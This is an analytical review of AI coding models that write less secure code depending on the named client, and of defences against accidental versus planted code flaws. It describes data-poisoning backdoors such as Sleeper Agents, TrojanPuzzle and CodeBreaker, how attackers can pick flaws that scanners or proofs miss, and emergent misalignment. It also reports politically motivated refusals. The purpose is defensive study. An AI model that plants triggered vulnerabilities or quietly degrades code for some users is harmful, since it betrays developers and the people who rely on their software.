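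The refusals are better evidence of political training. Booz Allen wrote pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether they concerned China or Russia, such as software for detecting Chinese or Russian state hackers. It reports that the Chinese models helped with the tasks about Russia and refused the ones about China. But the claim in its appendix that they did so "in all cases" contradicts the refusal rates of 8% to 80% in its chart.

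### A later test with real attacks

The AI company Hirundo tested one of these models more rigorously in October 2026. It had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which let users log in and store a private text, and changed only the client named in the system prompt. Hirundo then ran the finished programs and attacked them with the exploits from BaxBench (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*).

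*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. In nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group, any user could read everyone else's private texts, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Even with a security hint, 74% of the programs for the US contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% of those for a neutral client.

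This design avoids several earlier problems. Both defence contractors do the same kind of work, the model ran on Hirundo's own computers, and a successful attack is better evidence than a judge's score. With 190 programs for each contractor, the gap between 70% and 59% has a p-value of about 0.025. This is decent evidence for one comparison, but the gap would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the three gaps that Hirundo emphasises.

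The result also covers only one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The average gap across ordinary programming tasks is probably smaller. Uren (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even on this task, the Chinese contractor's programs failed more than half the time. A developer who used this model would need to check its code whoever the client was.

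Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its political bias, using a method called behavioural unlearning, after which the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria calls this proof that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, though in a model that runs locally it could hardly be anywhere else. It is harder to establish whether political training put it there.

The unlearning experiment gives some support to that idea but lacks an important control, the same amount of further training on an unrelated subject. Without it, Hirundo can't rule out that the gaps shrank because any further training disturbs the model's behaviour. One significant gap, between the US contractor and a neutral client, also remained in the modified model. Hirundo interprets this gap as a response to the type of organisation rather than the country.

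Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result, since it repairs models for organisations that use them. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen also sell services that benefit from concern about AI security. No independent team appears to have repeated either Booz Allen's or Hirundo's test. The developers have offered no explanation. DeepSeek did not answer the *Washington Post*'s questions about the CrowdStrike results, and none of the four Chinese companies replied to Fox News for its article *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded to Hirundo's study by 1 November 2026.

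### The case for and against sabotage

Some American commentators treat these results as a security threat whatever the cause. Within a week, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a brief linking CrowdStrike's findings to foreign influence and cyber espionage (FDD, 2025). Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike manager, called R1 a "Loyal Language Model" and a supply-chain risk, according to Cyber Daily. In November 2026, a joint investigation led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded that the security of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss.

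The companies are more cautious about intent in their own technical reports. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the generated code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Yet Booz Allen wrote in the headline announcing the study that Chinese models "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code, and in the report it recommends banning them from US government work and critical infrastructure.

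Booz Allen's statement about backdoors concerns hidden ways into the programs the models wrote, such as a secret password, and not backdoors in the models themselves. A model with a planted trigger could write only ordinary flaws, such as SQL injection, so the absence of such backdoors in the programs doesn't rule out a planted trigger.

A government that wanted to weaken its opponents' software would have a motive for sabotage, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a developer could train a model to carry it out. But much of the observed behaviour would make poor sabotage. R1 refused 45% of requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, which draws attention to the political term. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a financial institution in Tibet wasn't valid PHP, so its user would have had to repair it before anyone could exploit it. The safest code in CrowdStrike's first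 release went to American clients, which is odd if the aim was to attack the United States.

The small effects are harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues' doctored model wrote a planted flaw in 95% of cases when the trigger was present, while the Tibet wording raised R1's rate of insecure code by only eight percentage points. A careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like chance, but if we accept that explanation, almost any result could count as evidence of sabotage.

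Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, told Fox News that the Booz Allen study seemed credible but that it was "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these particular triggers. Heim suspected that the flaws were a side effect of political fine-tuning and thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London was more critical, arguing that real government employees would be unlikely to announce their employer in a prompt and that the evidence did not support claims about Chinese models as a class.

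Heim partly answered the point about unnatural prompts. A coding agent reads a project's files, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the company or agency that owns it, so the agent could pick up the cue without anyone typing it. None of the three companies tested this.

### Could political training weaken code by accident?

China requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that threatens national unity. Tests suggest that developers have trained their models to comply. US government evaluators found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, another MATS project, describes Chinese models that refuse to discuss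 such subjects, play them down or lie about them.

Training of this kind might make code worse when the resulting tendency to refuse is too weak to stop the model from answering. When CrowdStrike examined R1's reasoning about Falun Gong, it found cases in which the model called the group sensitive, planned the program in detail anyway, and then declined to write it. In an example from Booz Allen, MiniMax M2.5 recited a rule against military work and then wrote air-defence software that tried to load six libraries that don't exist.

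One example can't establish a cause, and the rule in this case was about military work, not Chinese politics. An American model with a similar rule might also produce worse code. Kroiz and Singh found no drop in R1's programming ability when they added political terms, which counts against a general loss of quality. Among Booz Allen's Chinese models, the two that refused most often also had the largest increases in vulnerabilities, which fits this explanation, but with only four models that would happen by chance one time in six.

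### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike proposes a related explanation called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in areas the training never covered. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies a vulnerable program without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that argued AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful, while the original model gave no harmful answers.

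A control experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests why. They trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not start to misbehave elsewhere. Since the code was the same in both cases, the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant, which was malicious when it secretly gave someone dangerous code but helpful when it supplied an example for a class.

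The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model then gave harmful answers to other questions too, mostly when the trigger was present, so a cue can switch on broad misbehaviour as well as one planted flaw.

CrowdStrike suggests that something similar happened to R1 by accident. Political training may have taught the model to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with bad things, and a prompt that mentions them may then bring out bad behaviour in general, including insecure code. This would explain why the effect extends to the Islamic State.

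But Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and found broad misbehaviour, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation runs in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code. The experiment's control also shows that the effect depends on what the training examples imply about the assistant, and a model that learns to decline questions about Tibet politely may not learn anything malicious. Emergent misalignment makes CrowdStrike's explanation possible, but nobody has shown that political training makes a model write insecure code.

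Other possible explanations are more ordinary. The *Washington Post* suggested that training data may contain many more good examples of software for American clients than for Tibetan ones. Earlier experiments on wording and surrounding code also showed that untampered models respond to many features of a prompt. Political terms may just be the features that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen chose to test.

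### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sabotage | The same exploitable flaws appear repeatedly, in working code, for clients an attacker would want to reach |
| Side effect of political training | The gap appears only after that training and is largest for the subjects it covered |
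| Emergent misalignment | The same political terms also lead to harmful answers outside programming |
| Ordinary sensitivity to context | Western models and unpolitical phrases show gaps of similar size |
| Chance | The gap disappears in a larger test |

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. A researcher could publish the wordings, tasks and statistical tests in advance, then run exploit tests on several hundred programs for each client. The tests should include Chinese and American agencies, several Western models and a range of groups that different countries regard as hostile. If Western models also wrote worse code for the Islamic State but not for the Uyghurs, only the Uyghur result would need a political explanation.

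Researchers could test the effect of political training directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model that hasn't had any. One copy would learn to refuse or distort answers on certain political subjects, and the other would get the same amount of training on something neutral. Neither copy's training data would include code. If only the first copy then wrote less secure programs for clients connected with those subjects, political training could produce such flaws by accident. That wouldn't prove that it did so in R1 or Qwen3-Coder, but sabotage would no longer be needed to explain their flaws.

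The developers could go further by testing versions of their models saved before and after each stage of training. A gap that first appeared during political fine-tuning would point to a side effect. If it first appeared during training on code, they could search that data for examples that pair vulnerable programs with particular clients. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developers had released the real versions and the complete data.

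## Do the same measures work against both?

A company that finds insecure code in its products often can't tell whether the flaws were accidental or planted. It can still act on the finished code, the model that wrote it, or the model's training data. The cause matters least for finished code, because checking it involves only the code itself.

### Checks on finished code

As in the clinic example, a scanner flags ECB whatever its cause, and the developer fixes it in the same way.

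Detection rates can still differ, because an attacker can aim for a scanner's blind spots. If w_k is the share of flaws that belong to type k, and d_k is the share of those that the scanner detects, its overall detection rate is

D = Σₖ w_k d_k

Suppose a scanner detects 95% of SQL injection flaws, 80% of uses of ECB encryption and 2% of calculations that reserve too little memory. If these types make up 50%, 30% and 20% of accidental flaws, the scanner detects about 72% of accidental flaws. An attacker who plants only memory flaws gets 98% of them past the scanner.

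The numbers above are invented, but scanners do have this blind spot. The six scanners that Blain and Noiseux compared missed 88 of 90 flaws that a solver had proved. The two catches were luck, because Semgrep flagged a risky text-handling function in the same programs and missed the faulty calculation. Two analysers made for C, Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer, found nothing in 80 flawed C programs. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the solver-based checker, and the comparison used only flaws that checker had found, so it couldn't reveal flaws that the scanners catch and the checker misses.

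Some poisoning attacks, such as CodeBreaker, deliberately evade scanners. Detection also depends on which scanner is used. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to count the flaws in their doctored models' code, so CodeQL evidently detects them, but they report that the attack remained effective against another scanner, CodeShield.

Exploit tests miss flaws that nobody has written an attack for, and someone planting a flaw could look for those gaps too. The main poisoning experiments counted flaws with scanners or by inspection, so the case for using exploit tests against planted flaws rests on argument rather than experiments. Human reviewers missed many accidental and planted flaws.

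Protection built into a programming language also works the same way whether a flaw is accidental or planted. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven flaws by running the code, and only one attempt failed, because Python 3.12 itself blocked the malicious file path.

### What a formal proof covers

A test tries only some inputs, while a formal proof covers every input within its stated limits. Even a ten-byte input has 256¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, too many to try.

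Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash.

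OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. Claude proved that the test programs could not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified each step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

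These bugs were in existing libraries, so they are evidence about accidental flaws in ordinary software, not about AI-written or planted ones. But the proof would also rule out a planted memory overflow, even if an attacker deliberately chose the kind that the six scanners missed.

An attacker can choose a flaw that the proof doesn't cover. The clinic's program could encrypt with ECB or lack a permission check and still be proved free of memory errors. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, the formal description of what the program must do. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. To exclude ECB, someone would have to specify that the program never uses it for confidential data.

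Anthropic's proofs are also limited to single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V chips, so they don't cover library code that a test program never calls. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean different things by "formally verified".

Rocq checks every step of a proof, so a company doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it, but it does have to trust the specification. If one poisoned model wrote both the program and its specification, it could leave out the requirement that the program violates, so someone else should write or check the specification.

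### Secure fine-tuning on a poisoned model

Secure fine-tuning made some untampered models write safer code, though results varied widely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, tried it on a poisoned model as well. Their seven methods leave the original weights alone and train a much smaller set of extra numbers. LoRA, for example, adds a correction to a weight matrix W in the form of two thin matrices:

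W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction has only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many. Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning instead train numbers that go in front of the prompt, as does SVEN, which was also among the seven.

The researchers trained eight untampered models on 140,668 Python files that they had checked or repaired. Prompt-tuning usually worked best. For the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model, it raised the share of answers that compiled and passed the security scan from 33% to 47%.

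They then poisoned a copy of CodeGen with the TrojanPuzzle attack and applied the same seven methods. They tested four weaknesses with nine prompts each, all containing the trigger. Path traversal lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder, and untrusted deserialization rebuilds program objects from data an attacker may have altered. The table shows how many answers were vulnerable.

| Further training | Path traversal | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Untrusted deserialization | Total of 36 |
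|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| QLoRA | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| LoRA | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| (IA)³ | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| SVEN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| P-Tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Prefix-tuning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Prompt-tuning | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The drop from 19 to 7 is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01 if the answers are independent). Most of it comes from cross-site scripting and deserialization. Path traversal fell only partly, and SQL injection did not fall at all. Four methods produced more SQL injection than before, but a difference of one or two answers in nine could easily be chance.

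Lee and colleagues found the opposite of this SQL injection result in untampered models, where prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning cut SQL and command injection by about 92%. But the result is weak evidence that planted SQL injection resists treatment. The poisoned model wrote only three vulnerable answers to begin with, and they may have been accidental, since the researchers who tested it don't report how often a clean CodeGen fails on the same nine prompts.

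Without a baseline, the total is also hard to interpret. The best two methods removed the whole effect of the attack if a clean CodeGen would have written seven vulnerable answers to the 36 prompts, but left more than a third of it if a clean CodeGen would have written none. Path traversal is less ambiguous, because the methods also worked poorly against it in untampered models.

Other experiments were less encouraging. Tran and colleagues poisoned a model, then retrained it on 8,000 secure scripts. When triggered, it still wrote the planted flaw 60% of the time for SQL injection, down from 72%, and 82% to 98% of the time for four other weaknesses, compared with 86% to 98% before. When they applied SVEN to their poisoned models, the planted flaws became much rarer, but the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. Lee and colleagues don't report how much of their poisoned model's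 code compiled after the extra training, so broken programs could account for some of their improvement too.

The attack by Tran and colleagues was stronger and used thousands of poisoned examples. The retraining data also lacked the trigger, which probably protected the backdoor, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning did best on CodeGen, possibly because they put trained numbers in front of every prompt, including those with the trigger, but nobody has tested this explanation.

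Security hints greatly improved some untampered models, but changed the doctored models' share of vulnerable answers to triggered prompts by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Changing how the model picks its words

Lee and colleagues also changed the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. If P(y) is the model's probability for token y, temperature T turns it into

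P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / Σ P(y′)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, while near 0 it always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that compiled and passed the scan by an average of 38 percentage points across the eight untampered models. This gain is surprisingly large, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

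Suppose the clinic's model gives ECB a probability of 0.6 and GCM 0.4. It writes ECB every time at temperature 0 and 60% of the time at temperature 1. If an attacker has raised the probability of ECB to 0.95, the higher temperature barely helps. The higher temperature also makes a model that prefers GCM less safe. Lee and colleagues didn't test this setting on the poisoned model.

### Backdoor defences on untampered models

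*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse question of whether defences against planted backdoors also help with accidental weaknesses. It used natural triggers in six untampered models. Most of the tasks involved analysing code: judging whether it was defective, finding it in a search or summarising it. One task was repairing short functions, but none required writing a new program.

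To find the triggers, the researchers used software that searches for a variable or function name t that pushes the model f towards a chosen wrong answer y:

t* = argmin_t average loss( f(x with t inserted), y )

The average is taken over many pieces of code, so the resulting name works across many of them. In one case, renaming one variable moved an example with a password-like key written into the code from sixth to second place in the search results. A developer looking for code to copy would then be more likely to see the insecure example.

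The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, which worked nearly 100% of the time on the defect task. The researchers traced the natural triggers partly to skewed training data, where certain words appeared unusually often with certain answers. Removing such a word from a trigger weakened it much more than removing other words did.

They then tried five defences. The table shows how often the natural triggers still changed the answer on the defect task.

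| Defence | What it does | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation clustering | Removes training examples that form a small, separate group in the model's internal activity | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | Removes training examples with words that make the code less predictable | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | Changes training so that the model relies less on any one cue | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
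| CodePurify | Replaces suspicious names in the input | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to ignore triggers already found | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.2% |

The first four helped some models and left others unchanged or worse, with equally inconsistent results on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Inputs with a planted trigger form a separate cluster in the deeper layers of a backdoored model, while inputs with a natural trigger stay mixed with ordinary ones and are therefore hard to detect with a defence that looks for anything unusual.

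Unlearning, which comes from a defence designed for planted backdoors, worked on almost all the triggers tested. Using it requires knowing the trigger and the wrong answer, but not how the two became linked. The test was favourable, though, because it used triggers that the search had already found. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger the search missed could still work almost as well as before. Their improved search found a much more varied set of triggers, so the original list was probably incomplete.

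The models were also poor at the defect task. CodeBERT was right only 61% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and such uncertain predictions are easy to flip. The results are therefore a reason not to assume that a backdoor defence will fix accidental weaknesses, but they can't show how often it would fail in a model that writes programs.

### Removing vulnerable training files

A company can also clean its data before training. Xia's comparison showed that removing files with known flaws reduces accidental insecurity, but there are many such files. Lee and colleagues scanned 150,000 Python files from GitHub and flagged 26,147. Automatic tools repaired about a third of those, and three experts checked the remaining 17,907 in three weeks. Each expert checked about 400 files per working day, at little more than a minute per file, so they probably missed some flaws. GitHub's corpus of nearly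 10 million repositories is far too large to check this way.

Insecure code is sometimes more common than the secure alternative. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 841 Java samples that call a random-number function in CodeSearchNet, a widely used public dataset, and found that 684 used a weak source of randomness. A weak source is fine for rolling dice in a game but dangerous for generating passwords. Deleting all 684 samples would leave a model with few examples of the task, so a company would have to repair files as well as remove them.

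The same filter can have very different effects on the two causes. In Improta's experiment, Semgrep flagged 35 of 60 poisoned examples, or 58%. Take the earlier corpus of 10,000 encryption examples, 2,000 of them with ECB, and suppose a filter removes 58% of those 2,000. The share of ECB falls from 20% to

840 / (8,000 + 840) ≈ 9.5%

so a model that matches its data would make the mistake less than half as often. A backdoor may depend more on how many poisoned examples remain. If an attacker needs 250 and the filter removes 58%, planting 600 would leave 252. The real number for insecure code is unknown, but an imperfect filter could halve accidental flaws and leave a backdoor intact.

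### Checking where the data came from

Provenance checks are aimed at planted data and trace who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Wang, Yang and colleagues note in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) that most machine-learning practitioners use datasets from a few elite institutions, which makes it harder for an unknown publisher to spread a poisoned one. But reputable datasets can contain files from outsiders. Popularity is also a weak sign that a repository is trustworthy, since people can buy stars and followers.

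Checking where training code comes from should do little against accidental flaws. CodeSearchNet draws on popular open-source projects, yet most of its Java code for generating random numbers uses a weak source of randomness. Such checks could plausibly keep out planted data, but none of these studies measured how much they stop.

### Looking for outliers in the training data

Spectral signatures are a way to find poisoned examples without knowing the flaw or the trigger. The software trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal activity for each example as a list of numbers, R(x). It then finds the direction v in which these lists vary most and gives each example a score:

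score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R̄ is the average over all examples. If ordinary examples lie between −1 and 1 along v and the poisoned ones lie near 4, the ordinary ones score at most 1 and the poisoned ones about 16. The company removes the highest-scoring examples and trains again.

In practice, the groups often overlap. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 combinations of settings against nine attacks on models that summarise code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after cleaning, with the usual settings and with the best ones found.

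| Kind of trigger | Share of data poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Always the same | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied by fixed rules | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied by fixed rules | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varied by fixed rules | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each program | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each program | 5% | 0% | 0% |
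| Adapted to each program | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The usual settings failed almost completely against four of the nine attacks. Better settings helped, but the researchers identified them after seeing the results. The best settings depend on how much of the data is poisoned, which a company wouldn't know. With 1% poisoned, comparing examples along ten or more directions helped, while fewer directions worked slightly better at 5% and 10%. The tests also removed 10% or 15% of the data, so with 1% poisoned, at least nine in ten discarded examples were clean.

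Le and colleagues found that the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted an attack's survival much better than the share of poison removed, which was a poor predictor. This again suggests that the data a filter leaves behind matters most.

Very small attacks are even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a summarising model with 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, and spectral signatures detected none of them.

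Outlier detection is unlikely to remove common accidental flaws. If 684 of 841 examples use weak randomness, the secure examples are the outliers, and removing them could make the model worse. Activation clustering, which also looks for unusual groups, gave inconsistent results against natural triggers.

Training settings also affected the two causes differently. Wang and colleagues found that one backdoor worked in over 30% of cases when the model learned from one example at a time but never with larger batches. When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size and six other training settings, natural triggers stayed about as effective. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast makes sense if natural triggers come from patterns spread throughout the data.

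### A poisoned reference library

Some coding assistants look up similar code in a library of examples and add it to the prompt. An attacker who can add insecure examples to that library may influence the answer without changing the model. Lin and colleagues built CodeGuarder to counter this and tested it on four untampered models.

CodeGuarder splits a request into smaller tasks and looks up security advice for each one in a collection built from about 12,000 real vulnerabilities and their fixes. It favours advice about flaws that are common in AI-written code, and adds the advice to the prompt alongside the code examples the assistant looks up. The researchers tested it with one clean library of examples and two poisoned ones. In the harder case, the attacker knew each request and added the five most similar vulnerable examples. In the other, the attacker had to guess which examples the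 assistant would often look up.

| Library | Secure answers without CodeGuarder | Secure answers with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned by someone who knows the requests | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poisoned by someone who does not | 60.1% | 73.2% |

Lin and colleagues highlight gains of 20%, 32% and 22%, but these are relative increases. In percentage points, the gains are 12, 16 and 13.

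Most of CodeGuarder's benefit is a general improvement in security, not protection against the attack. In the harder case, poisoning lowered security by 10.3 points without CodeGuarder and 6.6 points with it, so the attack still did nearly two thirds of its damage. The other attack hardly reduced security even without CodeGuarder, so it is a weak test of resistance to poisoning. A pattern-based detector judged the answers, so these figures leave out anything it can't recognise.

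CodeGuarder's benefit depended on the type of flaw. With DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, it prevented 89% of a broad class of memory errors but only 8% of path traversal flaws, which had also been hard to prevent with secure fine-tuning.

CodeGuarder helps with both accidental flaws and planted library examples because it gives the model better information as it writes code. It may not help if the model itself is poisoned. Security hints had almost no effect on the poisoned models, and although CodeGuarder's advice is more detailed, nobody has tested it on them.

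### The measures compared

In this table, "tested" means an experiment evaluated the measure against flaws with that cause, even if the measure failed. "Argued" means there is a reason to expect the result but no direct test.

| Measure | Accidental weaknesses | Planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of finished code | Tested: finds some types and misses others | Tested: an attacker can choose flaws that scanners miss |
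| Exploit tests | Tested: prove real flaws but miss some | Argued: should work if an attack covers the planted flaw |
| Formal proof | Tested on existing libraries: excludes the flaws it specifies | Argued: same protection, but an attacker can choose a flaw outside the specification |
| Human review | Tested: misses many flaws | Tested: misses many flaws |
| Security hints | Tested: from a large gain to a slight loss | Tested: almost no effect on doctored models |
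| Secure fine-tuning | Tested: often helps, but results vary | Tested: partial success on one model, little on another |
| Higher sampling temperature | Tested: large gain in one study | Unknown |
| Unlearning known triggers | Tested on code analysis: works on the triggers found | Argued: designed for this, but only for triggers someone has found |
| Removing vulnerable training files | Tested: safer code | Tested: finds some poisoned files; effect on a backdoor unknown |
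| Provenance checks | Argued: little effect | Argued: make planting harder |
| Outlier detection in training data | Tested on code analysis: inconsistent | Tested: depends on settings and can miss very small attacks |
| Scanning a model with CodeScan | Argued: may report a bad habit as poisoning | Tested: finds most planted flaws but doesn't remove them |
| Security advice from CodeGuarder | Tested: helps | Tested for a poisoned library: helps; unknown for a poisoned model |
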